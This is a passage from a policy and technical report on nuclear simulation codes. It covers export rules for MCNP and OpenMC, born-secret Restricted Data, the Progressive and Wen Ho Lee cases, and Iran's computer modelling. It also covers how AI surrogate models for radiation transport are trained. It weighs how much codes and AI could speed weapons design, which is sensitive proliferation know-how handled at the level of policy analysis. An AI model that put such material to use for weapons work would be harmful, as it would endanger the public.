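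A colleague with Indian citizenship would find the process harder because India is not on the list, even if he lives in Germany and works for a German employer. He would need approval from the Energy Department's nonproliferation office, which decides case by case. The office might allow him to use MCNP only on RSICC's secure cloud server, in which case operators of other clusters may not give him access. RSICC set up the server partly for international projects such as ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France.

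RSICC's practice goes further than Part 810. Under the RSICC agreement, the Energy Department reviews all requests from citizens of unlisted countries, whichever code they ask for. A program that Commerce controls only lightly under 0D999 may still need the Energy Department's approval if RSICC distributes it.

MCNP is widely distributed despite the controls. Valentine's slides of June 2023 report more than 24,000 copies distributed since 2010. His 2024 paper gives more than 23,000, probably from an earlier count. About half went to American universities and to organisations that RSICC's government sponsors support, over 27 per cent went abroad, and over 22 per cent went to other American customers. There may be fewer users than copies, because one user may have received several versions.

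Valentine also gives the total number of RSICC packages of all kinds that each country received over the decade to 2023. The United States received 44,381, followed by Canada with 1,746 and France with 1,211. China received 146, although it is not on the Appendix A list. The slide does not show which packages these were, and most of RSICC's 2,000 packages are not subject to Part 810.

### Published programs and OpenMC

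Part 810 does not apply to information available to anyone without restriction, to technology already published or prepared for publication, or to the results of fundamental research. Until 2015, the department treated transfers of public information as generally authorized. The National Law Review noted that the revised rule exempts them entirely.

Part 810 exempts fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The Department of Energy gives the example of a university that plans to model a new reactor design with a foreign-owned company. The work is exempt if the university will publish all the results, but it comes under Part 810 if the company may first review them and remove its trade secrets, even if the modelling is the same.

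OpenMC qualifies as published technology, and probably also as a result of fundamental research. The department's definitions do not name open-source software, but a program that anyone may copy from a public website is clearly published. The Commerce rules also exclude published software, so 0D999 does not apply to OpenMC.

The exemption covers the program but not everything people do with it. The department warns that an analysis of public information may need authorization if the analysis itself is not public. An American consultant who uses OpenMC to help design a reactor for a client in an unlisted country is giving assistance that Part 810 regulates. An unpublished input file describing a company's reactor core could count as technical data.

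A student in an unlisted country thus needs individual approval to use MCNP but can install OpenMC immediately. The case for still controlling MCNP depends on its advantages over OpenMC and weakens as open-source codes build up their own validation records.

The Department of Energy exempts an unpublished academic paper only if someone has properly authorized its release. By the same reasoning, leaking a program would be unlikely to exempt it. A user who posted MCNP online, for example, would be breaking its licence.

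### Catch-all controls

No list can include every program that might help a weapons project, so governments also use catch-all controls, which restrict unlisted goods according to their use. When the Bureau of Export Administration eased sanctions on North Korea, it quoted the American version, which bars anyone from knowingly exporting an item covered by the Commerce regulations to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use, including work on nuclear explosives.

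A software company can normally sell a crash-simulation program to an engineering firm in most countries without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the customer will use the program to develop a nuclear weapon. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that the customer will do so, and the bureau urged exporters to look for warning signs, which it calls red flags. Commerce also names organisations on its Entity List so that sellers do not have to work out those organisations' intentions.

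How well a catch-all control works depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. RSICC learns much of this by asking about employer and purpose, but a company that sells ordinary engineering software through a website may not have comparable information. The control also does not apply to published programs, because the Commerce regulations do not cover them. A separate Commerce rule forbids Americans to support foreign nuclear weapons work, whatever software they use, but it does not restrict the software itself.

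### Rules outside the United States

International agreements cover simulation codes in less detail than American law does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, has one list for nuclear equipment and materials and another for dual-use goods. Most of the software and technology it controls is related to equipment on those lists. Neither list has an entry for neutron transport or hydrodynamics codes in general, but the group's guidelines include a catch-all for unlisted goods that may contribute to a nuclear explosive.

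The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a closer equivalent to Category XVI. Its munitions list includes software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments carry out both agreements through their own laws, so countries can reach different decisions under the same entry.

The European Union combines the international lists in a regulation that binds all its members. It controls software specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of listed nuclear goods, including reactors. This could cover a program for designing reactor cores, but is less likely to cover a general transport code that hospitals also use. The regulation exempts software in the public domain, which would include OpenMC, and has its own catch-all for items that may be intended for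 weapons of mass destruction.

European law also has no direct equivalent of the American deemed export. Its controls depend mainly on where recipients live, not their citizenship. The Indian engineer in Germany could therefore normally use a German code on the same terms as his German colleague. The American restriction on MCNP would still apply to him, because RSICC's licence and export rules cover the program in Germany too.

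The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs another distribution service, the Data Bank, from Paris. It collects codes from participating countries and supplies them to registered organisations, under conditions that the codes' owners set. These codes include TRIPOLI-4, a French Monte Carlo code that competes with MCNP. Valentine describes RSICC as the sole distributor of MCNP, so the Data Bank is not an alternative source for that code. RSICC also distributes Serpent, a Finnish reactor physics code, for research use only.

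## Nuclear knowledge that is secret from the moment it exists

American law protects the most sensitive nuclear information as Restricted Data, a category stricter than export control. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the Manhattan Project's wartime controls in peacetime. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced it and kept the category.

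### The definition

The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduces the definition. Restricted Data means all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. If a university physicist with no access to secrets works out how a nuclear weapon functions, her results are Restricted Data as soon as they exist. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

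Taken literally, the third item covers the physics of every nuclear power station, but the government has declassified most of that physics. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Department of Energy regulation that implements this part of the Act, lists subjects that officials presume to be unclassified, including mathematics, physics, engineering and civilian power reactors, but not uranium enrichment. It also lists subjects they presume to be Restricted Data, such as detailed weapon designs, features found only in military reactors, and material properties that matter mainly for analysing nuclear explosions. The transport equation is therefore unclassified, but some of the data a weapons code needs are secret.

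Most other American secrets come under a presidential order and are called National Security Information. An official has to decide to classify them.

| | Restricted Data | National Security Information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How protection begins | The information fits the Act's definition | An official classifies it | The information fits a description in the export rules |
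| Whose information it can be | Anyone's | The government's | Anyone's |
| Who may receive it | People with government authorization | People with government authorization | Americans freely, foreigners according to the rules for their country |
| How protection ends | The government declassifies it | A set date or event arrives, or an official declassifies it | Someone lawfully publishes it, in most cases |

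The Atomic Energy Act, which is part of the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, also lets the Energy and Defense departments move data about the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

In practice, classification is less automatic than the Act's wording suggests. The Department of Energy presumes that new information fitting the definition is secret until its Director of Classification decides. The director considers how widely known the information is, how much it would help a foreign weapons programme and how much the public would gain from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information.

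Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy can classify information that private people produce without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly, though it need not reveal any details. *Nuclear Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2021) reports that the government last used this power in 2001 and calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". A private researcher may therefore have no official answer on whether her work is classified until the Secretary or deputy decides, even though the Act's definition already covers it.

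The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule planned to take effect on 13 July 2026, would make the regulation that sets these procedures expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it, but the Act's definition would remain.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under the U.S. Code, communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has "reason to believe" the data will have either effect. The maximum sentence is life in prison for intent and ten years for reason to believe. Both rules apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully.

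Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under these provisions only if the person has the stronger, deliberate intent. A separate section of the U.S. Code covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorized person. Under that section, the prosecutor does not have to prove any expected harm, but the maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

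None of these provisions makes it a crime simply to work something out, so the university physicist commits no offence by completing her calculation. She could commit one by publishing it, and the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act, so the government does not have to wait until she publishes.

### United States v. Progressive

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he had little training in physics and relied on interviews with weapons scientists and on encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the weapon.

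According to the ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy in late February and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

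The government argued that it could restrict even information from public sources if drawing it together would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It said the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. It also argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the material and that other nations already had it or could get it.

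Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after offering both sides mediation by a panel that would have included weapons scientists and journalists. He found that some concepts in the article were vital to the weapon and not public, and that the article gave a fuller and more accurate account than anything in print. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it, since that would take a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He reasoned that a court could later correct a mistake that silenced a magazine, unlike one that led to nuclear war.

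American courts have rarely stopped a publication in advance, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* notes. This injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 another Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The government then dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether Warren had been right. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

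The case is a weak precedent. A trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts, and Warren relied on written statements without holding a full trial. Because he found that some of the concepts were not public, he did not have to decide whether a combination of purely public facts can be Restricted Data. He also wrote that the expected harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, so it is unclear how much his order depended on the born-secret doctrine.

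In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton article on how the Act might apply to AI, Zhang and Henderson interpret Warren's ruling to mean that once he had decided the information was dangerous, he assumed the magazine's publisher had reason to believe so. But officials had also warned the editors of the danger before the lawsuit, which gave him another basis for that conclusion. The ruling is therefore less helpful to a prosecutor whose defendant had no warning.

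### The Princeton student

Three years earlier, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, had used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. Nobody built the device, so the episode does not show that it would have worked.

Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute. Their article cites no document and gives no date for that decision, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Under the present rules, such a decision would result in a public notice.

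### The combination argument

The government's central claim in the *Progressive* case has three steps:

1. Each fact is public.
2. Together, the facts give a reader a capability that none of them gives alone.
3. The government may therefore protect the combination.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the government may restrict a sufficiently dangerous capability even when all its ingredients are public. Physics cannot establish that premise, because it is a claim about law and values.

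The second step is often true because choosing the right facts adds information. Warren noted that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but that none correctly described the American type. A writer who picks the right one tells readers something that none of the sources contained. Warren also pointed out that Morland needed the expertise to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or guess well. As an example of how long an idea can go unnoticed, he cited a mistake by French physicists in the late 1930s, who did not fully account for how neutrons from one fission cause others. No nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year.

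How much the combination adds depends on the reader. An article that would save a novice years of work might save a foreign weapons laboratory only a week. Warren mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph, to show that a few gifted people can work out what others miss. But a government with a serious weapons programme, the reader the law is most concerned about, would try to employ people like Taylor.

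Critics object that the argument has no obvious limit. Textbooks, review articles and investigative journalism combine public facts, and American courts presume that stopping a publication in advance is unconstitutional. An injunction can also prevent the public from judging the dispute. In a recording by MPR (1979), *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, said the order barred him from discussing the article's contents and even from confirming or denying what others had published.

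Warren replied that the exception is very narrow and requires grave and irreparable harm. His order covered only the technical passages, which he thought the public did not need for a debate about nuclear policy. Knoll and Morland disagreed because their subject was secrecy itself. They wanted to show that the government was hiding things that anyone could find, which is difficult to do without giving the details. The exception is easier to defend for a working weapon design than for an article whose main effect might be to embarrass officials.

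The other main objection is that such secrecy is futile. If a writer with little background in physics could assemble the information, a foreign government could too. Warren answered that delay is valuable, and that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. But the bomb's slow spread is weak evidence that secrecy works, since Warren also said that building one takes a large industry. Hansen's letter later showed how little time an injunction might gain.

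Enforcement can also draw attention to the secret. The Department of Energy forbids people with access to Restricted Data from commenting on suspected secrets in public sources, because a comment could confirm that the information is accurate. A lawsuit could do the same. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein said it is easy to doubt that thousands of tiny deletions from documents do much to slow the spread of weapons, but that some explicit information does have value. The objection that secrecy is futile is therefore stronger against protecting scattered details than against protecting a correct, complete account that nobody has yet published.

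### How secrecy passes to new documents

The combination argument is an ordinary rule inside the weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy allows classification by *association*, in which two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. For example, the name of a material and the name of a project might both be unclassified, while a sentence linking them is secret.

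The department also allows classification by *compilation*, when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection of unclassified items makes it sensitive. A table of several thousand simulation results could in principle be secret even if no single row was. These rules raise fewer free-speech problems than the *Progressive* case because they mostly affect people who agreed to secrecy as a condition of their work.

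New documents usually get their status through *derivative classification*, in which a trained reviewer applies decisions that the department has already made. Suppose a physicist runs a weapons code on a secret input file and puts a graph of the results in a report. She has to protect the draft at the highest level it might require. A reviewer who knows the subject then compares it with a classification guide, which lists what is secret, or with an earlier document whose secret passages are marked. If neither settles the matter, the draft goes to the Office of Classification, and the laboratory treats it as at least Secret in the meantime. Department officials also have to review the report before she can publish it.

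Reviewers check whether a report contains or reveals classified information. Such information stays classified when it is paraphrased, turned into a graph or moved from paper to a computer file. But a result is not classified just because a classified program produced it, which is how the government could declassify much of Lasnex's output without releasing the code. Information copied from a public website may also need review, because a leak does not automatically declassify anything.

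The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the department's existing data rules to AI. Staff must follow all security markings on the data they use to train a model, and must limit access to the model according to how sensitive those data are. Staff who are unsure whether information is classified must ask a classification specialist before entering it. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled data, they must follow the usual procedures for a spill.

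The policy does not settle whether a model trained on classified data is classified. It also excludes basic and applied research and AI used in national security systems, and these exclusions probably cover much of the weapons laboratories' work. Under the ordinary test, a reviewer would have to decide whether the model's weights contain or reveal a secret, but cannot do that by reading them like a report.

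## How much a simulation code helps someone without test data, materials or experience

A classification reviewer decides whether something reveals a secret. How much the secret would help someone is a separate question that depends on what that person already knows and owns.

### The counterfactual test

A weapons-design asset is something that lets its holder answer weapons-design questions they could not answer without it.

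Any estimate of how much a code helps has to account for substitutes and time saved. Someone who can download OpenMC gains little from a stolen copy of MCNP, apart from whatever MCNP does better. If a laboratory could have found an answer by itself in ten years but finds it in one with a code, the code has saved nine years, which may matter a great deal to a government that wants the answer soon.

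A simulation result is useful only if the user has reason to trust it. A code's value therefore depends partly on the experiments that validated it and the experience of the people who run it.

The test covers only design questions. Someone who has the code can pass it and still be no closer to having a weapon, for example because they lack the materials to build one. Governments worry mainly about the weapon, so a code's practical importance also depends on what other obstacles its holder faces.

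How much a simulation code helps depends greatly on who holds it. An established weapons state has its own codes, designers and test results. A state with a reactor programme has nuclear engineers and transport codes, and perhaps the means to make fissile material, but no test results. A small group, such as a terrorist organisation, has few specialists and no nuclear industry.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

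The main public dispute about the value of weapons codes arose from the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee, a mechanical engineer in the Los Alamos division that designs nuclear weapons. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave the government's account in *Statement for the Record* (2000). In 1993 and 1994 Lee moved the equivalent of 400,000 pages of files from the secure part of the laboratory's network to the open part, then copied them onto portable tapes. The work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. He made another tape in 1997.

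The tapes held source codes, data files on material properties, and input files, known as input decks, that described actual American weapons.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts under the Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act. Prosecutors did not allege that he had given the tapes to anyone, but seven were missing. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly about Lee's behaviour, and Judge James Parker ruled that Lee could go free before trial. Critics said that investigators had singled Lee out because he was ethnically Chinese, which Reno and Freeh denied.

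On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully keeping a tape of Restricted Data. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records a sentence of 278 days, which he had already served, and an agreement to dismiss the other 58 counts. Lee said he had destroyed the tapes. There was no trial, so no court decided how valuable the files were, but several senior weapons scientists had already given evidence on that question.

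Stephen Younger, who was in charge of nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance". He gave his reasons in *Written Statement of Stephen M. Younger* (2000). Most of the physics is public, but the choice of approximations is secret, and even experienced physicists could waste a great deal of time finding ones that are both accurate and fast enough. Some of the material data came from nuclear tests and cannot be obtained any other way. The input decks contained working designs. He argued that with all this, a country without nuclear weapons could design crude but effective ones without testing them.

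Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, disagreed. In his sworn *Declaration of Dr. Harold M. Agnew*, he said the codes would have little or no effect on the nuclear balance if China obtained them. China and the Soviet Union had written their own codes to suit their own materials, designs and factories, and had tested the resulting weapons. He thought no country would stockpile a weapon that it had not tested or that relied on another country's codes.

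John Richter, a weapons designer with 40 years at the laboratory, became known for saying that 99 per cent of the material was unclassified. He told a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2000 that he had meant only the source codes. He agreed with Younger that some of the data on materials could come only from tests, and that the designs were not public. But he compared an input deck to part of a recipe, which is of little use without a kitchen, ingredients and a skilled cook. The deck he had seen gave dimensions but left out the material specifications, manufacturing processes and quality controls, which he guessed would fill a foot of shelf space. For a mature nuclear power, he thought the loss was "marginally harmful, at worst".

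Parker wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) that all the scientists seemed credible and held "honest and powerfully conflicting beliefs". None of them had made a full public study of the tapes. Reno and Freeh complained that the defence experts had not reviewed the tapes. Younger told the U.S. Senate that he had worked from file listings and information about the files' contents.

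The scientists were also partly talking about different things. Agnew was discussing what the codes would do for a country that already had nuclear weapons, while Younger's most specific claim was about a country with none that obtained the whole collection. Richter partly conceded Younger's point, telling the court that the tapes could shift a regional balance of power in the wrong hands, but he doubted that any nation would use them to build a bomb.

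The testimony suggests that the source code was the least valuable part of the collection, which also included test data and designs. The prosecution's own account supports this, since Reno and Freeh wrote that newer test data on the 1997 tape would have made the earlier tapes much more useful. Younger's point about approximations is the main reason not to dismiss the code, since a recipient would learn which shortcuts American designers had found acceptable. This benefit is limited because the two sides disagreed about how serious the codes' flaws were, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, and an outsider might not know where the flaws lay.

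According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), American intelligence concluded in April 1999 that classified weapons information obtained by espionage had "probably accelerated" the development of new weapons by China, an established weapons state. President Clinton had said two weeks earlier that China had only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years. Both can be true, because a country can develop designs faster without deploying many more weapons. The intelligence finding was about weapons information in general, so it does not show that simulation codes were responsible.

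### Computer modelling in Iran

The witnesses in the Lee case had to imagine what a foreign country would do with the files, but there is a real example. Iran, which had a civil nuclear programme but no test data, modelled a nuclear weapon on computers, according to international inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work in November 2011. Information from member governments indicated that Iran had carried out modelling studies before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, some of which made sense only for a nuclear explosive. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* lists the modelling of nuclear yield among the activities described.

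Iran denied ever modelling a nuclear explosive. It told inspectors that its published papers on neutron calculations came from one person's research, and showed them the related doctoral thesis. It said its hydrodynamic modelling was for conventional weapons and declined to discuss it. The inspectors noticed that some of the published papers shared wording and numerical values with the studies that member governments had described.

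The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and accepted that some of the hydrodynamic work could apply to conventional explosives. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said in a statement that Iran's activities had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* described the later modelling as necessary for developing a weapon but not sufficient for a design.

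The IAEA found that Iran's coordinated programme ended in 2003, yet some modelling took place afterwards. A few people with computers can continue such work after a government has closed the workshops and test sites. The Iranian case cannot show how far modelling might have taken a determined programme, because the calculations may have remained fragmentary for political rather than technical reasons.

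Section T of the first annex to the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The clause banned using transport and hydrodynamics codes for this purpose, but not the codes themselves, which Iran needed for its reactors and other civil work. An inspector would therefore have had to know what was in the input files to identify a violation.

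The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the agreed limits on its nuclear work. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions in September 2025, and in October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the restrictions.

In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (2024), Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright examined 157 papers chosen from several hundred recent Iranian scientific publications. They concluded that Iran was probably violating Section T by spreading weapons-related modelling across universities and describing it as civilian or conventional military work. They also reported that Iranian researchers could modify open-source codes and improve them with experimental results.

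This is a research institute's interpretation of published papers, not a finding by inspectors or an intelligence agency. Readers can rarely tell the purpose of a paper on shock waves or neutron transport from the paper itself, and Gorwitz and colleagues note that cover stories for such work are hard to assess. The point about open-source codes is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on judging intent. If Iranian researchers could adapt public programs, refusing them an export-controlled one would have made only a modest difference.

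### Material and engineering as the real obstacles

Many specialists think that codes matter little because other parts of making a nuclear weapon are harder. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, calls acquiring enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium the most significant technological barrier. Neither exists in nature in usable form, and producing them takes specialised plants. The experts also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise.

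The argument can be put in terms of time. Suppose a country works on material and design in parallel, and that these take times $T_m$ and $T_d$. It cannot assemble a weapon until both are finished, so the programme takes at least

$$T = \max(T_m,\ T_d)$$

If a weapons programme needs eight years to obtain material and three years to design the weapon, and does both at the same time, a code that cuts the design work to one year still leaves the total at eight. The code passes the counterfactual test only because it answers design questions sooner.

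History supports this view. The Manhattan Project succeeded without modern codes, and Richter reminded the U.S. Senate that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had not been tested. A country willing to accept a crude weapon may therefore need neither an advanced code nor a test. Younger, who valued the codes most highly, agreed that a realistic threat would still require nuclear materials, special engineering and fabrication skills, and capable scientists.

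Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. New technology does not automatically supply it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report the scholar Montgomery's view that technical complexity and weak institutions may make it hard for states to integrate emerging technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment.

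The weak point in the time argument is its assumption that obtaining the material takes longest. A country with a large enrichment industry may already have done most of that work for civil reasons. Once it has the material, any time it saves on design shortens the whole programme.

Computing may also lower the material barrier. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI and advanced manufacturing would make secret enrichment easier. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) describes how AI could detect faults in production equipment, improve its operation and eventually help discover new methods. However, the precision of such systems depends on good training data, which a newcomer would not have, and the paper found few discovery tools ready for nuclear use in 2023. If the experts' fear is justified, it is a reason to worry about AI in fuel production, but it does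 not make a weapons-physics code more important.

### Simulation as a substitute for visible tests

Other analysts argue that codes matter because they remove steps that outsiders can see. Monitoring stations around the world can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test. Allison and Herzog write that countries can increasingly use simulations, often run on commercial or open-source programs, for calculations and design checks that once needed extensive human effort or full-scale tests.

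They also point out that inspectors have long concentrated on fissile material because the later stages of weapons work can take place in small laboratories and are difficult to observe. A country could design a weapon in secret while its civil programme built up the ability to make material. The design could then be ready when the material was, and other governments would have less warning between the country's decision to build a weapon and the finished product. This argument does not depend on material being easy to get.

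Large language models might add to the effect. Allison and Herzog expect them to replace some of the experienced people a programme would otherwise need, because companies train the models in mathematics, coding and science for ordinary commercial reasons. In their worst case, leading AI systems would rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

To explore how the balance might change, Allison and Herzog define an index

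$$\mathrm{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

where $P$ is a country's ability to hide a weapons programme and $D$ is the ability of others to detect it. They start with $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50, so the index begins at −30, which favours detection. In their main scenarios $P$ rises quickly and then levels off, while $D$ jumps only when a crisis prompts governments to act. They present the index as a way to organise thinking and not as a forecast. It cannot settle whether simulation really replaces tests, because the assumed growth of $P$ already contains an answer.

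The main difficulty for the substitution argument is validation, because a newcomer running an open-source program has no nuclear test data to check the results against. The developers of the American codes had data from more than a thousand tests, as Younger wrote. Non-nuclear experiments can check parts of the newcomer's calculation, but each one increases the risk of discovery. Younger's claim that a newcomer could do without tests was about someone who had the American codes, data and designs together.

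A newcomer might still accept the uncertainty of an untested weapon. A government that wants a weapon mainly to frighten its neighbours does not need to predict the yield closely, and its neighbours cannot be sure that the weapon would fail. Agnew's rule that no country would stockpile an untested weapon describes the habits of the large nuclear powers, but is less convincing as a prediction of what an isolated government would do in a crisis.

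### What a code adds for each holder

For an established weapons state, Agnew and Richter make the stronger argument about source code. Such a state has programs it has checked against its own tests, and it can train surrogate models on them if it wants faster answers. Richter told the U.S. Senate that American analysts had studied foreign weapons with interest but had not rushed to copy them.

Foreign test data and designs could still help a large power, because the large powers no longer carry out nuclear tests. Younger thought that another nuclear power could use the American files to maintain or improve its arsenal and to look for weaknesses in American weapons. Agnew's argument about stockpiling new designs does not rule out these uses. The likely gain is an improvement to an existing arsenal, which falls far short of changing the global balance.

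The amount of help a code provides varies most for a state with a reactor programme. A general neutron code adds little, because the state can use OpenMC and probably has reactor codes already. A general hydrodynamics code may add somewhat more, although many civil versions exist. A complete weapons package, with code, material data and tested designs, would add much more, because the state could not produce the test results without conducting tests.

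How much that would shorten the programme depends on how soon the state could have enough nuclear material. If that is years away, the time argument applies and the package mainly gives the state confidence. If the state already has the material or could make it within months, the design work may take the longest, and Younger's warning and Richter's remark about regional power become serious. There is no public case of a state that got a weapon sooner because it had better codes, so this conclusion rests on expert judgement and on reasoning about the steps in a weapons programme. The state would also need enough computing power to run the codes, which is why governments have at times restricted exports of supercomputers.

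The evidence strongly suggests that material and engineering are the main obstacles for a small group. Such a group cannot build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy nuclear material, and no code helps with that. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist who gave evidence for Lee, said that only people already deeply engaged in weapons design could profit from the tapes, and then only marginally. Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia National Laboratories, insisted that the tapes contained everything needed for a thermonuclear weapon. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, even he agreed that building a nuclear bomb is not easy, even with the blueprint.

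## How AI surrogate models are trained and how well they perform

A detailed run of a simulation code can take hours on a large computer. Designers and safety analysts often need thousands of runs to compare many versions of a design or find out how much each uncertain input matters. A surrogate model can estimate the results almost at once, but its makers first have to run the simulation code to produce the training data.

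### From simulation runs to a working network

Gonzales, Schotthöfer and Hauck (2026) released the data, software and training settings for *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport*, so anyone can follow how they built their models. One of their test problems, Lattice, is a two-dimensional toy reactor assembly with a particle source inside a checkerboard of materials. They built surrogates for it in five steps.

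1. They chose which inputs to vary and over what range. Lattice has two: how strongly one material absorbs particles and how strongly the other scatters them. With 40 values of the first and 20 of the second, there were 800 combinations.
2. They ran a deterministic transport code on every combination, using a fine grid of about 80,000 cells. Computer scheduling and similar problems spoiled some runs, which left 707.
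3. They divided these at random into 494 runs for training, 106 for checking progress and 107 for the final test.
4. They trained a network to predict the density of particles in each cell at the end of the simulation, given the cell's position and material. Training made 500 passes through the 494 runs and took about an hour and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs). They kept the version that did best on the 106 checking runs.
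5. They compared its predictions with the 107 runs it had never processed.

Machine-learning researchers call the 106 checking runs the validation set, but all five steps compare the network with the code, not with experiment. A surrogate that matched the code perfectly in the final test would still reproduce every error in how the code models real materials.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The team's other problem, Hohlraum, is a simplified version of the radiation enclosure around the fuel in some laser-fusion experiments. Its layout depends on eight inputs, and three values of each give 6,561 combinations. The team picked 1,000 of them at random and got 846 usable runs. A common alternative, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, so even a small number of runs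 is spread evenly.

### What the training minimises

The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. In its simplest form it is the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions in run $i$, $y_i$ for the code's result, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for its prediction.

This loss suits neutron problems poorly, because the flux near a source can be many thousands of times the flux behind a shield. Squared errors near the source swamp all the others. Patel, Ganapol and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operator Surrogates for Two-Dimensional Neutron Flux Estimation*, used a relative loss instead, which divides the error in each case by the size of the correct answer:

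$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

Weak and strong sources then count equally, but bright regions still dominate within each case. Shielding engineers care most about the dim regions, where people stand. The team therefore also trained networks to output the logarithm of the flux. This reduced errors in the dim regions, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about 2.7 and hardly changed overall accuracy.

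Makers can also add a term for the number they need in the end. Gonzales and colleagues wanted the total absorption $A$ in a chosen region, so they used, in simplified form,

$$L=L_{\text{field}}+\lambda\left(\frac{A_{\text{network}}-A_{\text{code}}}{A_{\text{code}}}\right)^2$$

with a small $\lambda$ that sets how much the total matters compared with the cell-by-cell errors.

### Predicting one number, a whole field or a correction

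The simplest surrogate takes a few numbers and returns one. A worked example in NVIDIA's *Accelerate Clean, Modular, Nuclear Reactor Design with AI Physics* shows what this can lose. A reactor core has around 50,000 fuel pins, too many to simulate individually in full detail. Engineers simulate one pin closely and condense the result into an average cross section for use in a coarser model of the core:

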